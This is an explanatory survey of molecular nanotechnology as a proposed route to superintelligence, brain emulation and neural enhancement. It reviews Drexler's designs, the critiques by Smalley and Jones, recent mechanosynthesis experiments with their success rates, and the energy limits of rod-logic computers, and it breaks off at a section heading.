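# Molecular nanotechnology as a route to superintelligence, brain emulation and neural enhancement, and its effect on growth

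## What nanotechnology was expected to do for intelligence

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed ability to build large, complex products by controlling where individual atoms or small molecules bond. Nobody has achieved it. Since the 1980s its advocates have argued that it would transform medicine, industry and spaceflight. Some also argued that it would lead to minds more capable than any human mind, and that technology would then advance at an unprecedented rate.

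That further claim combines several separate ones. Atomically precise parts might make computers dense enough to run a machine intelligence. Tiny instruments might record a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce it. Devices inside a living brain might connect it to outside computers or rebuild its tissue. These proposals depend on different sciences, and any of them could fail while the others succeed.

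### What counts as molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler divided all technology into two styles. "Bulk technology" handles atoms in large groups, and Drexler included both flint axes and silicon chips in it. Chipmakers of the time projected patterns of light onto silicon, and each transistor they made still held trillions of atoms whose individual positions nobody had chosen. "Molecular technology", which Drexler also called "nanotechnology", would handle individual atoms and molecules with precision. He argued in part that living cells already do something like this. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA.

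The meaning of "nanotechnology" has since shifted, and most of what companies now sell under that name consists of nanomaterials, such as particles and coatings whose useful properties come from their small size. Chipmakers also work at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), but they still use patterned light, deposited films and etching. By Drexler's definition this is bulk technology, because it still handles atoms in groups, though smaller ones. In a letter printed with a later edition of the book, Drexler complained that his vision seemed from a distance to have attracted vast funding, while molecular manufacturing had been a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. He blamed a misreading of what he had written about "replicating assemblers", machines that build things, including more machines like themselves. A better coating or a smaller transistor is therefore little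 evidence about molecular nanotechnology unless somebody has shown control over individual bonds.

Mechanosynthesis means making a chemical bond at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) contrast it with ordinary chemistry in solution. Their assembler would push molecules together and supply any energy the reaction needs by physical force. A nanofactory is a proposed machine in which many molecular devices work in parallel to build objects of visible size. *Looking Forward*, a popular introduction on the Foresight Institute's website, describes a hypothetical automated factory a million times smaller and a million times faster than usual. A replicator is a machine, or a whole set of factories, that can build a complete copy of itself. A nanorobot is a proposed device, about the size of a cell or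 smaller, that senses, moves and acts inside the body.

### Brains, emulations and superintelligence

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. It does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change when the brain learns.

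Whole-brain emulation would also need that information, because it means making a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The older name is uploading. Bostrom (1998) described it as scanning the brain's synaptic structure and running the same computations on a computer. He was a philosopher then drafting an FAQ for the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to exceed human biological limits. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) added a gradual version, in which people replace parts of the brain over time until nothing biological remains.

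Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Bostrom (1998), in his *FAQ*, deliberately left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers, or a human brain with extra circuitry. Proposals as different as faster chips and brain implants can therefore both be described as routes to superintelligence.

Intelligence amplification means raising the intelligence of existing human beings by any method, including quite ordinary ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) applied the term to computer networks and better interfaces, and thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Neurohacking is the narrower and more drastic practice of directly altering a brain's cells, wiring or chemistry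 to change how it thinks.

### How the two subjects were joined

Nanotechnology was linked to machine intelligence from the start. In one paragraph of the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky went from stacking atoms to devices that repair living cells, and then to intelligent machines made of trillions of tiny processors working in parallel.

Vinge's essay gave the best-known name, "singularity", to the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He credited Drexler with showing how far technical progress might go, but his forecast did not need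 nanotechnology. He based it on the trend in ordinary computer hardware, on which he thought the first three routes largely depended.

Transhumanist writers of the 1990s linked nanotechnology more closely to intelligence. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) told someone who had praised the technology in *Fortune* magazine that he was missing the more powerful half of it. Yudkowsky argued that if we could redesign our bodies, we could also redesign our minds by speeding up neurons, adding new ones and rearranging them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) now considered artificial intelligence the best candidate for creating a greater-than-human mind, and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity first.

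Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought all these ideas together, with sections on three-dimensional molecular computing, scanning the brain with nanobots (his word for nanorobots), uploading, brain-machine interfaces and redesigning the brain. Kurzweil predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge, and that the result would be trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence was in 2005.

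Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, considered the reverse order, in which superintelligence comes first, and listed advanced molecular manufacturing among the things it could then develop quickly.

### The four proposed links

Nanotechnology was expected to provide denser computers for running machine intelligence. Smaller components would allow more computation in a given volume and, if the designs work, for a given amount of energy. Whether that produces intelligence depends on how far hardware can substitute for understanding. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's later book of the same name, reports his view that with more hardware people would need less understanding to build machine intelligence, and that brute-force methods would become more likely. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky argued nearly the opposite, that a mind would require a great deal of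 original design, and that a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware would not be enough. Vinge's view was between these two. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machine minds would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

**Scanning and emulating a brain.** Nanorobots would record the brain's structure from inside, and a molecular computer would then run the model. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes a way to do this without nanorobots. Technicians would cut a brain into slices and image them, software would assemble the images into a three-dimensional map, and a sufficiently large computer would run models of how the basic elements operate. Both methods need those models from another source, because scanning alone doesn't provide them at any resolution.

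Nanodevices were expected to connect living brains to computers. Vinge thought a slow link, of perhaps 100 bits per second, might work without precise targeting, because people are good at learning to use new channels, and that it would greatly help stroke patients. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require a very large web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision is organised. Nanodevices address the need for electrodes but not the need for that knowledge. Vinge also thought adding a fast new channel to the brain would be far harder than using an existing one, and he was certain that simply inserting a grid of receivers would fail. Kurzweil has since proposed connecting the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers outside the skull.

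**Repair or redesign of brain tissue.** Minsky's foreword imagined devices that travel along capillaries and then enter and repair cells. Healthy tissue gives repair a known target, but nobody has a specification for a better brain to guide redesign. *Sites*, Yudkowsky's own 1996 announcement of two new web pages, gave a reason for caution that he called Algernon's Law: any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The reasoning is that natural selection would probably have found an easy improvement already if it had no serious drawback. This doesn't rule out enhancement, because a drawback that mattered to our ancestors, such as needing more food, may be trivial now, but it suggests looking for the drawback in any proposed enhancement.

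| Proposed link | What nanotechnology would supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Denser computers that run machine intelligence | More computation per unit of volume and energy | Programs or learning methods that turn computation into intelligence |
| Scanning and emulating a brain | Instruments that record fine structure throughout the brain; a computer large enough to run the model | Models of how neurons and synapses behave; knowledge of which details matter |
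| Nanodevices that connect a living brain to computers | Very many small, precisely placed sensors and stimulators | An understanding of the brain's signals; outside programs worth connecting to; evidence of safety |
| Repair or redesign of brain tissue | Tools that work on single cells and synapses | A diagnosis, for repair; a better design, for enhancement; long trials in people |

The problems in the right-hand column are mostly in neuroscience and computer science, with hardly any in manufacturing. A nanofactory could help with the first two fields only indirectly, by making better instruments and cheaper computers.

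The four links also differ in how much intelligence they might produce. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he considered brain-computer interfaces unlikely to yield superintelligence and thought that enhancing biological brains might yield a weak form of it. Only artificial intelligence and whole-brain emulation could lead to full superintelligence. On this view, enhanced people might still matter a good deal, because they could do the research that leads to artificial intelligence and emulation.

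Both Vinge and the transhumanists drew confidence from the number of routes. The 1998 *FAQ*'s section on practicalities argued that nanotechnology and superintelligence can each be reached by several independent paths, so if one is blocked, people can try another. This argument works when the paths are independent, but the nanotechnological versions of the four links all depend on atomically precise construction. If that construction doesn't work, they all fail, leaving ordinary chips, scans of sliced brains, conventional electrodes and drugs.

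### Three tests

The most basic question about any of these links is whether physics and engineering allow it. Even if a design breaks no physical law, someone still has to find a way to build the device and keep it working, possibly inside a warm, wet and crowded brain.

The bottleneck test is whether a lack of nanotechnology is holding the link back. Even when a link is feasible, nanotechnology may not be the bottleneck, either because older methods will get there anyway or because the real obstacle is in the right-hand column of the table. People had seen this by August 1999, when one participant in the mailing-list debate *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* recalled an estimate of 2040 for uploading without any nanotechnology. The same debate included the suggestion that the nanotechnology of 2020 might support uploading kiosks in supermarkets.

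A link passes the feedback test if its results speed up its own further improvement. A better computer that helps engineers design the next computer passes, at least to some degree. A treatment that makes people smarter may also pass, but slowly. Yudkowsky, in a 1998 message headed *Re: Singularity*, called intelligence enhancement a two-stage cycle in which the technology enhances people, who then improve the technology. The surgical methods he had in mind needed years of lead time and worked properly only if they began in infancy. He expected artificial intelligence to get there first because it could improve itself in a single step.

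Feedback matters so much because it affects doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Savings that earn 7% a year double in roughly ten years, so a deposit of 1,000 pounds becomes about 2,000 after one decade, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three. The doubling time stays at ten years however large the balance grows. If the bank also raised the interest rate each time the balance grew, each doubling would take less time than the one before. The strongest kind of feedback would shorten technology's doubling time in the same way.

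Computers could match the human brain's computing power within decades even if their doubling time stayed constant. Vinge reported on a workshop in 1992 at which a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the figure Yudkowsky used in 1996, the smaller gap would close in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50. Denser computers could shorten either wait, but at this rate the disagreement over how much computing a brain does changes the estimate by 35 years.

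In his own forecast, Yudkowsky put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12, a gap that closes in about 25 years if speed doubles every eighteen months. He supposed that feedback would then begin, because the researchers would themselves be running on the computers and each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next, from eighteen months to nine to four and a half. These intervals add up to three years, so computing power "goes to infinity" in about 2025. The forecast for the first 25 years requires only that the existing trend continue, but the last three years require research to depend on thinking speed alone, with no waiting for experiments, factories or materials. Yudkowsky admitted in the same message that the argument as he had stated it was "totally implausible", noting that a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days.

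## Building with single atoms: the claims and the experiments

All four links, when they rely on nanotechnology, need machines that can place atoms quickly and in enormous numbers. *Engines of Creation* described such machines mostly in words. Drexler gave figures for them in *Nanosystems* (1992), an engineering study that is still the main source for what a working system might do.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reprints the list of capabilities that opens Drexler's *Nanosystems*. One device would carry out more than a million bonding operations per second and position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A production system would assemble a kilogram of objects in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. In the same time it could double its capital stock by building as much productive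 equipment as it started with. The list also includes extremely dense mechanical computers. All of these figures are calculated for designs that exist only on paper.

An arm performing a million operations per second would need an average tip speed of only 10 centimetres per second if the tip travelled 100 nanometres for each operation. Rintamaki, a sympathetic reader who was planning his own experiments, concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds and strengths Drexler gave. He also concluded that only a handful of people had published relevant experiments.

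### From feedstock to finished object

The factory in Drexler's design takes in a liquid containing small carbon compounds and first has to pick out the right molecules. The wall between the liquid and the interior holds many tiny wheels, each with pockets that fit one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up its molecule on the liquid side, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the other side. Several wheels in series would remove nearly all the impurities. Purity matters because the interior is a vacuum with exposed reactive parts, and a stray water molecule could ruin one of them.

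Inside, machines fasten each molecule to a carrier and strip it down until one end is highly reactive. A belt then brings the loaded carrier up against a growing part. The reactive end bonds to the part, and the belt takes the empty carrier back for reloading. Drexler called these machines mills. Each one repeats a single operation, like a station on a bottling line, so it needs very little control. Programmable arms of about four million atoms each would do the less repetitive work.

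The mills make blocks a few nanometres across, and other machines join these into larger blocks, and then into still larger ones. If every stage doubled the length of the blocks, 27 stages would take them from one nanometre to about 13 centimetres. Larger machines move more slowly but have far fewer pieces to handle, so the later stages can keep up with the earlier ones. Nearly all the bonding of individual molecules happens at the start, so the factory needs a huge number of devices there. It also has to power them all, remove their waste heat and reject bad blocks before they end up inside bigger ones.

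### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and thermal motion

The best-known critic of this scheme was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow ball of sixty carbon atoms. He made two objections in his *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a chemical reaction involves the motion of perhaps ten atoms in a very small space. A machine that controlled all of them would need a manipulator for each, and the manipulators wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms too. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the manipulator holding it, and the manipulator might then be unable to let go.

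Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold a whole molecule by one end and push its other, reactive end against a chosen spot. The bonds between its atoms would carry the rest of the molecule along. Rintamaki, who thinks Drexler won the argument, reports that Drexler answered the sticky-fingers objection by citing experiments in which people had already placed single atoms.

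The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley suggested that a machine with such control over reactions would need something like enzymes, and therefore water, which would rule out steel, silicon and most other materials an engineer wants. Drexler answered that his factory would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley concluded that simply moving two molecular objects together along a few directions could not produce precise chemistry. Researchers can test this claim with a microscope, unlike most of the exchange.

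Richard Jones, a physicist who works on polymers, raised different problems in *Soft Machines* (2004). He pointed out that water molecules constantly batter nanometre-sized objects, that water at this scale is as hard to move through as treacle, and that surfaces stick to each other. Cells make use of all these effects. Their proteins fold themselves up, meet the molecules they bind to through random collisions, and work by changing shape. Jones thought that engineers should copy this soft machinery, and that tiny rigid gears and bearings would have to overcome the same effects. He also doubted that small pieces of diamond would keep the shapes in the drawings, since atoms at a surface often rearrange.

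Heat typically displaces a part on a springy support by about √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero and s is the stiffness of the support. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a displacement of about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms on a silicon surface are more than ten times that distance apart, so the tool would rarely hit the wrong one. With a support a hundred times softer, the displacement is 0.2 nanometres, which is too large for the tool to choose between neighbours. Drexler's preference for stiff, diamond-like materials follows from this formula. Rintamaki considers that *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with Jones's concerns about positional uncertainty, though this defends the calculation and does not provide measurements from a working device.

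A US National Research Council committee considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that people could calculate the performance of such systems, but not that anyone could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or energy efficiency that a real system would reach. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

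Some of these objections concern physics and chemistry, and others concern engineering. If Smalley was right about the physics and chemistry, no amount of money or skill would produce a working assembler. Jones's doubt about surfaces is also physical, but it has to be settled separately for each material. Thermal motion is both a physical and an engineering problem, because physics determines its size at a given stiffness and temperature, but a designer can choose a stiffer support or a lower temperature. Friction, purification and the committee's worries about speed and error are engineering problems, but they could still make a physically possible system too slow or unreliable to be useful.

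### A microscope turned upside down

By 2003 there was some evidence against the strong form of Smalley's claim. Rintamaki describes a Japanese experiment that year that used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pick single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, at 78 kelvin (about −195°C). Such experiments are difficult because they depend on the last few atoms of the tip. The experimenter usually doesn't know how those atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change during a session.

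CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has spent years on this problem, with money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose book on self-replicating machines came up earlier, co-wrote its main experimental papers. The company began by replacing the tip, whose structure was unknown, with a molecule of known structure.

The first such molecule it described was tetrakis(iodomethyl)germane, a germanium atom with four short arms, each ending in iodine. Three of the arms act as legs that can bond to a silicon surface, while the fourth points away from it. Removing the iodine from the fourth arm exposes a radical, an atom with an unpaired electron that readily forms a bond. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the researchers, says a good tool should be symmetrical, with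 a rigid body and loose legs that match the spacing of the surface atoms. The work showed that the molecules attach as intended, and researchers later used them to build something.

For that, the company inverted the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally, the microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a flat sample and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap between them. The current changes steeply with distance, so a computer can turn it into a map of the surface. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used a blunt silicon pyramid as the moving part. Heating it to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at its tip. Upright molecules are thinly scattered across the flat sample below. Each has a rigid, cage-shaped body, three legs and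 a two-carbon head capped with iodine.

As the pyramid passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the pyramid's tip, which is also the workpiece. To carry out a reaction, the operator uses a voltage to remove the iodine from a molecule, lines the molecule up with a chosen atom on the terrace, switches the voltage off and brings the two sides together. The operator can then move to a fresh molecule on the sample and use it to inspect the result and carry out the next reaction.

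### What the microscope has built

Barrera and colleagues started by taking hydrogen atoms off silicon. They calculated that a hydrogen atom's energy would be about 2 electronvolts lower on the carbon tool than on the silicon, but that when the tool is at a distance, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents the transfer at low temperature. Moving the tool closer shrinks the barrier until it vanishes and the atom transfers. The operators advanced the tool 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre), then went 50 picometres deeper on each new try until the image changed.

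The experimenters removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. People quote this figure, but seven of those atoms came from a site next to the intended one, so the experimenters removed the intended atom in only 20 of the 28 trials. In the one trial that did not remove a single atom, the tool apparently broke, and its next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area. In 24 attempts to remove a second atom beside the first, they removed a single atom every time and the intended one 21 times.

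Adding material is harder than removing it. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) added carbon to silicon that they had covered with hydrogen to make it unreactive. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chosen spot, then pressed an uncapped tool against it. One end of the tool's two-carbon head bonded to a bare silicon atom. When they pulled the tool back, the carbon pair's bond to the tool broke rather than its bond to the silicon. The pair then tipped over and its other end bonded to the second bare silicon atom.

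They made an X of eighteen carbon atoms with nine such placements. They also put a second pair on top of one already in place, which opened up and joined the new pair to form a four-carbon chain. The longest sequence they give statistics for took four steps and produced two of these chains side by side. At 4 kelvin (−269°C), the structures survived for days and the single pairs for days to weeks.

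In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of tool on bare silicon, with much less consistent results. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then replaced the germanium atom that holds the tool's head with carbon, which grips the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time, and they used it to take out about ten atoms one after another in an L shape.

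| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from the chosen site | 4.4 K | 20 of 28 (71%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Remove a second hydrogen atom from the chosen site beside it | 4.4 K | 21 of 24 (88%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
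| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

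These results count against Smalley's final position. In every row of the table, the tool approached from a single direction, with no voltage to drive the reaction, and precise chemistry followed most of the time. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics publication with an obvious interest in molecular repair, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems, at least in these limited systems. That seems right. On bare silicon, the first tool behaved a lot like a sticky finger, often failing to release its carbon and pulling away some of the surface. But the company reduced the problem by covering the surface with hydrogen, and with the other tool it used the stickiness to remove atoms.

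The experiments do less to undermine Jones's concerns. They provide very little evidence about thermal motion in a warm machine, because at 4 kelvin there is hardly any. They do provide a small example of surfaces rearranging themselves. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously paired up in a new position halfway between the old ones. The researchers could match this result to a simulation, but a designer of gears would need to predict such changes over thousands of atoms.

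The numbers also warrant caution because the researchers identify their products from microscope images, changes in how the tool makes images after use, and simulations. This evidence is reasonable, but Blue and colleagues note that the images alone can't show exactly how the carbon atoms are bonded. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) supports the identification because it describes the same carbon structures on silicon made a different way, by breaking up ordinary gas molecules with electrons. However, it comes from the same group.

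None of this work had a journal reference by the summer of 2026. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, a 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, lists the first two papers as submitted for peer review, and the July 2026 paper on electron-induced carbon still cites them as preprints. Everyone who wrote the silicon-removal paper is or was affiliated with the company, which holds patents on the methods and keeps the underlying data private. Biostasis lists independent replication as something that has yet to happen. The older Japanese experiment makes it likely that the basic effect is real, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the success rates.

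### From one microscope to a kilogram

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5×10²⁵ atoms. To place them all in 10,000 seconds, a factory must place about 5×10²¹ per second. If each device places a million atoms per second, one at a time, the factory needs about 5×10¹⁵ devices.

This number is more plausible than it looks. An arm of four million carbon atoms weighs about 8×10⁻²⁰ kilograms, so all the arms together would weigh less than half a gram. The rest of the factory would weigh far more, but the obstacle is making so many devices, not finding the space and material for them.

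The main texts of the CBN papers don't give a time per operation, so there is no measured rate to compare with Drexler's million per second. For a rough comparison, the trials in the table total 763, from three papers with dozens of authors, and a single device of the kind Drexler described would perform that many operations in less than a thousandth of a second. Each trial on the real microscope involves several images and repeated approaches, with equipment that is enormous compared with the molecules. According to a reader's note in Rintamaki's review, the large piezoelectric parts that move the probe limit the speed of such microscopes, and a nanoscale arm would not have this limit.

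Suppose, very generously, that an automated microscope placed one pair of carbon atoms every minute and never made a mistake. It would need about 5×10¹⁹ years to build a kilogram, more than three billion times the age of the universe. Smalley calculated in 2001 that even a lone assembler performing a billion operations per second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of product. Everyone in the debate therefore agreed that one machine was useless for making things of visible size, and that the proposal depends on vast numbers of them.

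The same imaginary microscope could place the atoms of a single four-million-atom arm in under four years, but this would take two million operations. If mistakes couldn't be fixed, the operators would need a failure rate below about one in three million to have an even chance of finishing the arm without any. At present, roughly one carbon pair in fifteen goes wrong. Multiplying the four success rates for the pair of four-carbon chains gives about a 70% chance of completing that eight-atom pattern. Silicon removal succeeded in all 100 attempts, which is encouraging but can't rule out a true failure rate of nearly 4%.

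So the system would have to find and repair its errors. Blue and colleagues have begun to do this. When one operation left an unwanted silicon atom on the surface, they saw it in the image and removed it with another tool. A factory would have to do the same automatically for every kind of mistake, including those that later layers had already covered.

Nobody has yet covered anything with later layers. The carbon chains lie flat, with both ends attached to silicon, and nobody has used these tools to build a solid three-dimensional object. Nor has anybody used mechanosynthesis to make a moving part. The tools are disposable, whereas a mill would have to reload the same one millions of times. The sample carries many tool molecules, but the operator uses them one at a time, so there is no parallel production.

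Self-copying would matter most. If a device could build a copy of itself in 10,000 seconds, and every copy could do the same, 52 doublings would turn one device into 5×10¹⁵ in about six days. Such a doubling time is physically possible, since the bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double in about twenty minutes when it has plenty of food. But a bacterium starts with all the machinery it needs to copy itself, while the CBN microscope can't make any part of a microscope. Without self-copying, or some other cheap way to mass-produce the first devices, Drexler's kilogram in under three hours is unachievable even if every reaction works.

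### The protein route

Unlike the microscopes, living cells already have huge numbers of molecular machines working at once. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler proposed starting with cells. Engineers would design new proteins, have cells make them, and use these proteins to build better machines in several steps.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape. Each ribosome in a bacterium adds about ten to twenty amino acids per second, far slower than Drexler's imagined device, but a fast-growing cell has tens of thousands of ribosomes and a flask holds billions of cells. A microgram of a medium-sized protein contains about ten trillion molecules. They fold and assemble by themselves at ordinary temperatures, without anyone having to place them with a microscope.

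In 1981 the obstacle was that nobody could work out which sequence of amino acids would fold into a desired shape. Researchers have since made great progress, and can now design proteins unlike any in nature, some of which work as enzymes. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for software that predicts protein structures. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet and colleagues, 2022) describes proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring. Electron microscope images showed the two parts in several rotational positions. The parts can move relative to each other, but they have no motor, so their motion is thermal and isn't driven steadily in one direction.

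This route is much closer to Jones's advice than to the diamond machinery of *Nanosystems*. It addresses mass production from the start, tolerates thermal motion, and already has paying customers in medicine. Its weakness is the material. Proteins are soft, most work only in water, and cells build them from a limited set of amino acids. Better software can make the designs more accurate, but it can't make the proteins as stiff as diamond.

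Rintamaki regards protein-based nanotechnology as a possible way to bootstrap the vacuum-based kind, which he considers the final form of the technology. The transition would be awkward because the bare carbon radicals on CBN's tools need an almost perfect vacuum to last. In a cell, they would react with nearly the first molecule they touched. A protein machine that built stiff solids would therefore need chemistry in which the reactive groups don't react until the machine brings them together. Enzymes do something similar when they build shells and bone, but nobody has yet designed a protein machine that can follow instructions to build an arbitrary structure from such materials.

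## Denser computers as a route to machine superintelligence

The most important product for intelligence from a factory that could place atoms in bulk would be the computer. If smaller, more energy-efficient components made computation extremely cheap, people might search through vast numbers of candidate programs until they found an intelligent one, or train a very large learning system. Its owner could then run it faster, or in more copies, until it exceeded the best human minds.

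Drexler made an early version of this argument in *Engines of Creation*, where he expected engineers to use molecular machines to build hardware that copied the brain's structure but worked about a million times as fast. That approach still requires studying the brain. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought less understanding might be enough. He expected someone to use a nanocomputer to "brute-force an unFriendly AI", meaning an AI with no concern for human welfare. He expected the world to end shortly afterward. His view had evidently shifted since 1999, when he thought a mind would need a great deal of original design. One commenter on the 2008 piece doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough, and asked for a link to an argument that it would be.

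The most careful early version of the argument that cheaper computing would lead to superintelligence is Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). It estimated the brain's processing power and used Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to project when supercomputers would match it. Bostrom guessed that neuroscience would supply the principles for the software within about fifteen years. Molecular nanotechnology appears only in a note about the longer term and in a postscript from 2005, so the argument doesn't depend on how computing gets cheaper. The importance of nanotechnology to this route depends on how much nanocomputers would improve on ordinary chips, and how much that improvement would increase machine intelligence.

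### Drexler's rod logic

Drexler's best-known design for a nanocomputer uses sliding rods instead of electronics. The rods are about a nanometre wide and have knobs on them, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) explains how they would compute. Where two rods cross at right angles, a clock mechanism pushes the second rod, which moves unless a knob on the first blocks it. Each rod's position represents a bit, so each crossing makes one bit depend on another. Combining crossings gives a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit. Each crossing would occupy about 16 cubic nanometres.

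Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates and ten thousand registers for storing bits, in a cube 400 nanometres wide, smaller than most bacteria. It would perform about a billion operations per second on 60 billionths of a watt, or 1.7×10¹⁶ operations per second per watt. The opening list of capabilities in *Nanosystems* gives the round figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt.

Two other entries on that list, which Rintamaki reprints, are consistent with this one. Drexler claimed a compact parallel computer that runs 10²¹ instructions per second, and a cooling system that removes 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre. At 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, the computer would give off exactly as much heat as the system could remove from that volume. It would contain about a trillion of the small processors. A full cubic centimetre would hold about fifteen times as many,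 but they would produce more heat than the cooling system could remove.

The design has some obvious weaknesses. Atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and a push travels along a diamond rod at roughly 10,000 metres per second. A purely mechanical signal would therefore take a microsecond, or a thousand clock cycles, to cross one centimetre. Freitas thought electronic devices might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, but mechanical computers appealed to him partly because they are easier to understand and model. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's assumptions were suitably conservative except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. A computer with 10¹⁸ moving gates would have a great many chances to violate that assumption.

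### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where kT is the measure of thermal energy that also sets how far a molecular part jiggles. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1×10⁻²¹ joules, so the minimum is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure lowers the bit's entropy because it takes two possible starting states to the same final state. Since total entropy can't fall, the bit must release heat that raises the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. Experimenters have since observed this minimum.

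The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can do a lot of its work without erasing any. A NAND gate loses information, because an output of 1 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first input through unchanged and swaps the other two only if the first is 1, so the outputs determine the inputs and no information is lost. A computer made of Fredkin gates could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit, but it would have to keep its intermediate results and then run backwards to clear them, which takes extra time and storage. It would also have to run slowly enough to keep friction low.

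According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a conventional computer erases 0.1 to 1 bits per gate in each cycle, while a reversible one might average under 0.0001. Rod logic would already do much of its work reversibly, and in that part of the cycle each gate would lose only about 0.003 kT, or about 1.2×10⁻¹⁷ joules for a million gates. Resetting ten thousand registers would take at least 2.9×10⁻¹⁷ joules, so if every register reset in every cycle, erasure would account for about half of the 6×10⁻¹⁷ joules that the benchmark processor uses per operation. Erasing less often would reduce that half, though better bearings wouldn't. According to the same book, Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold.

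### Links and rotary joints

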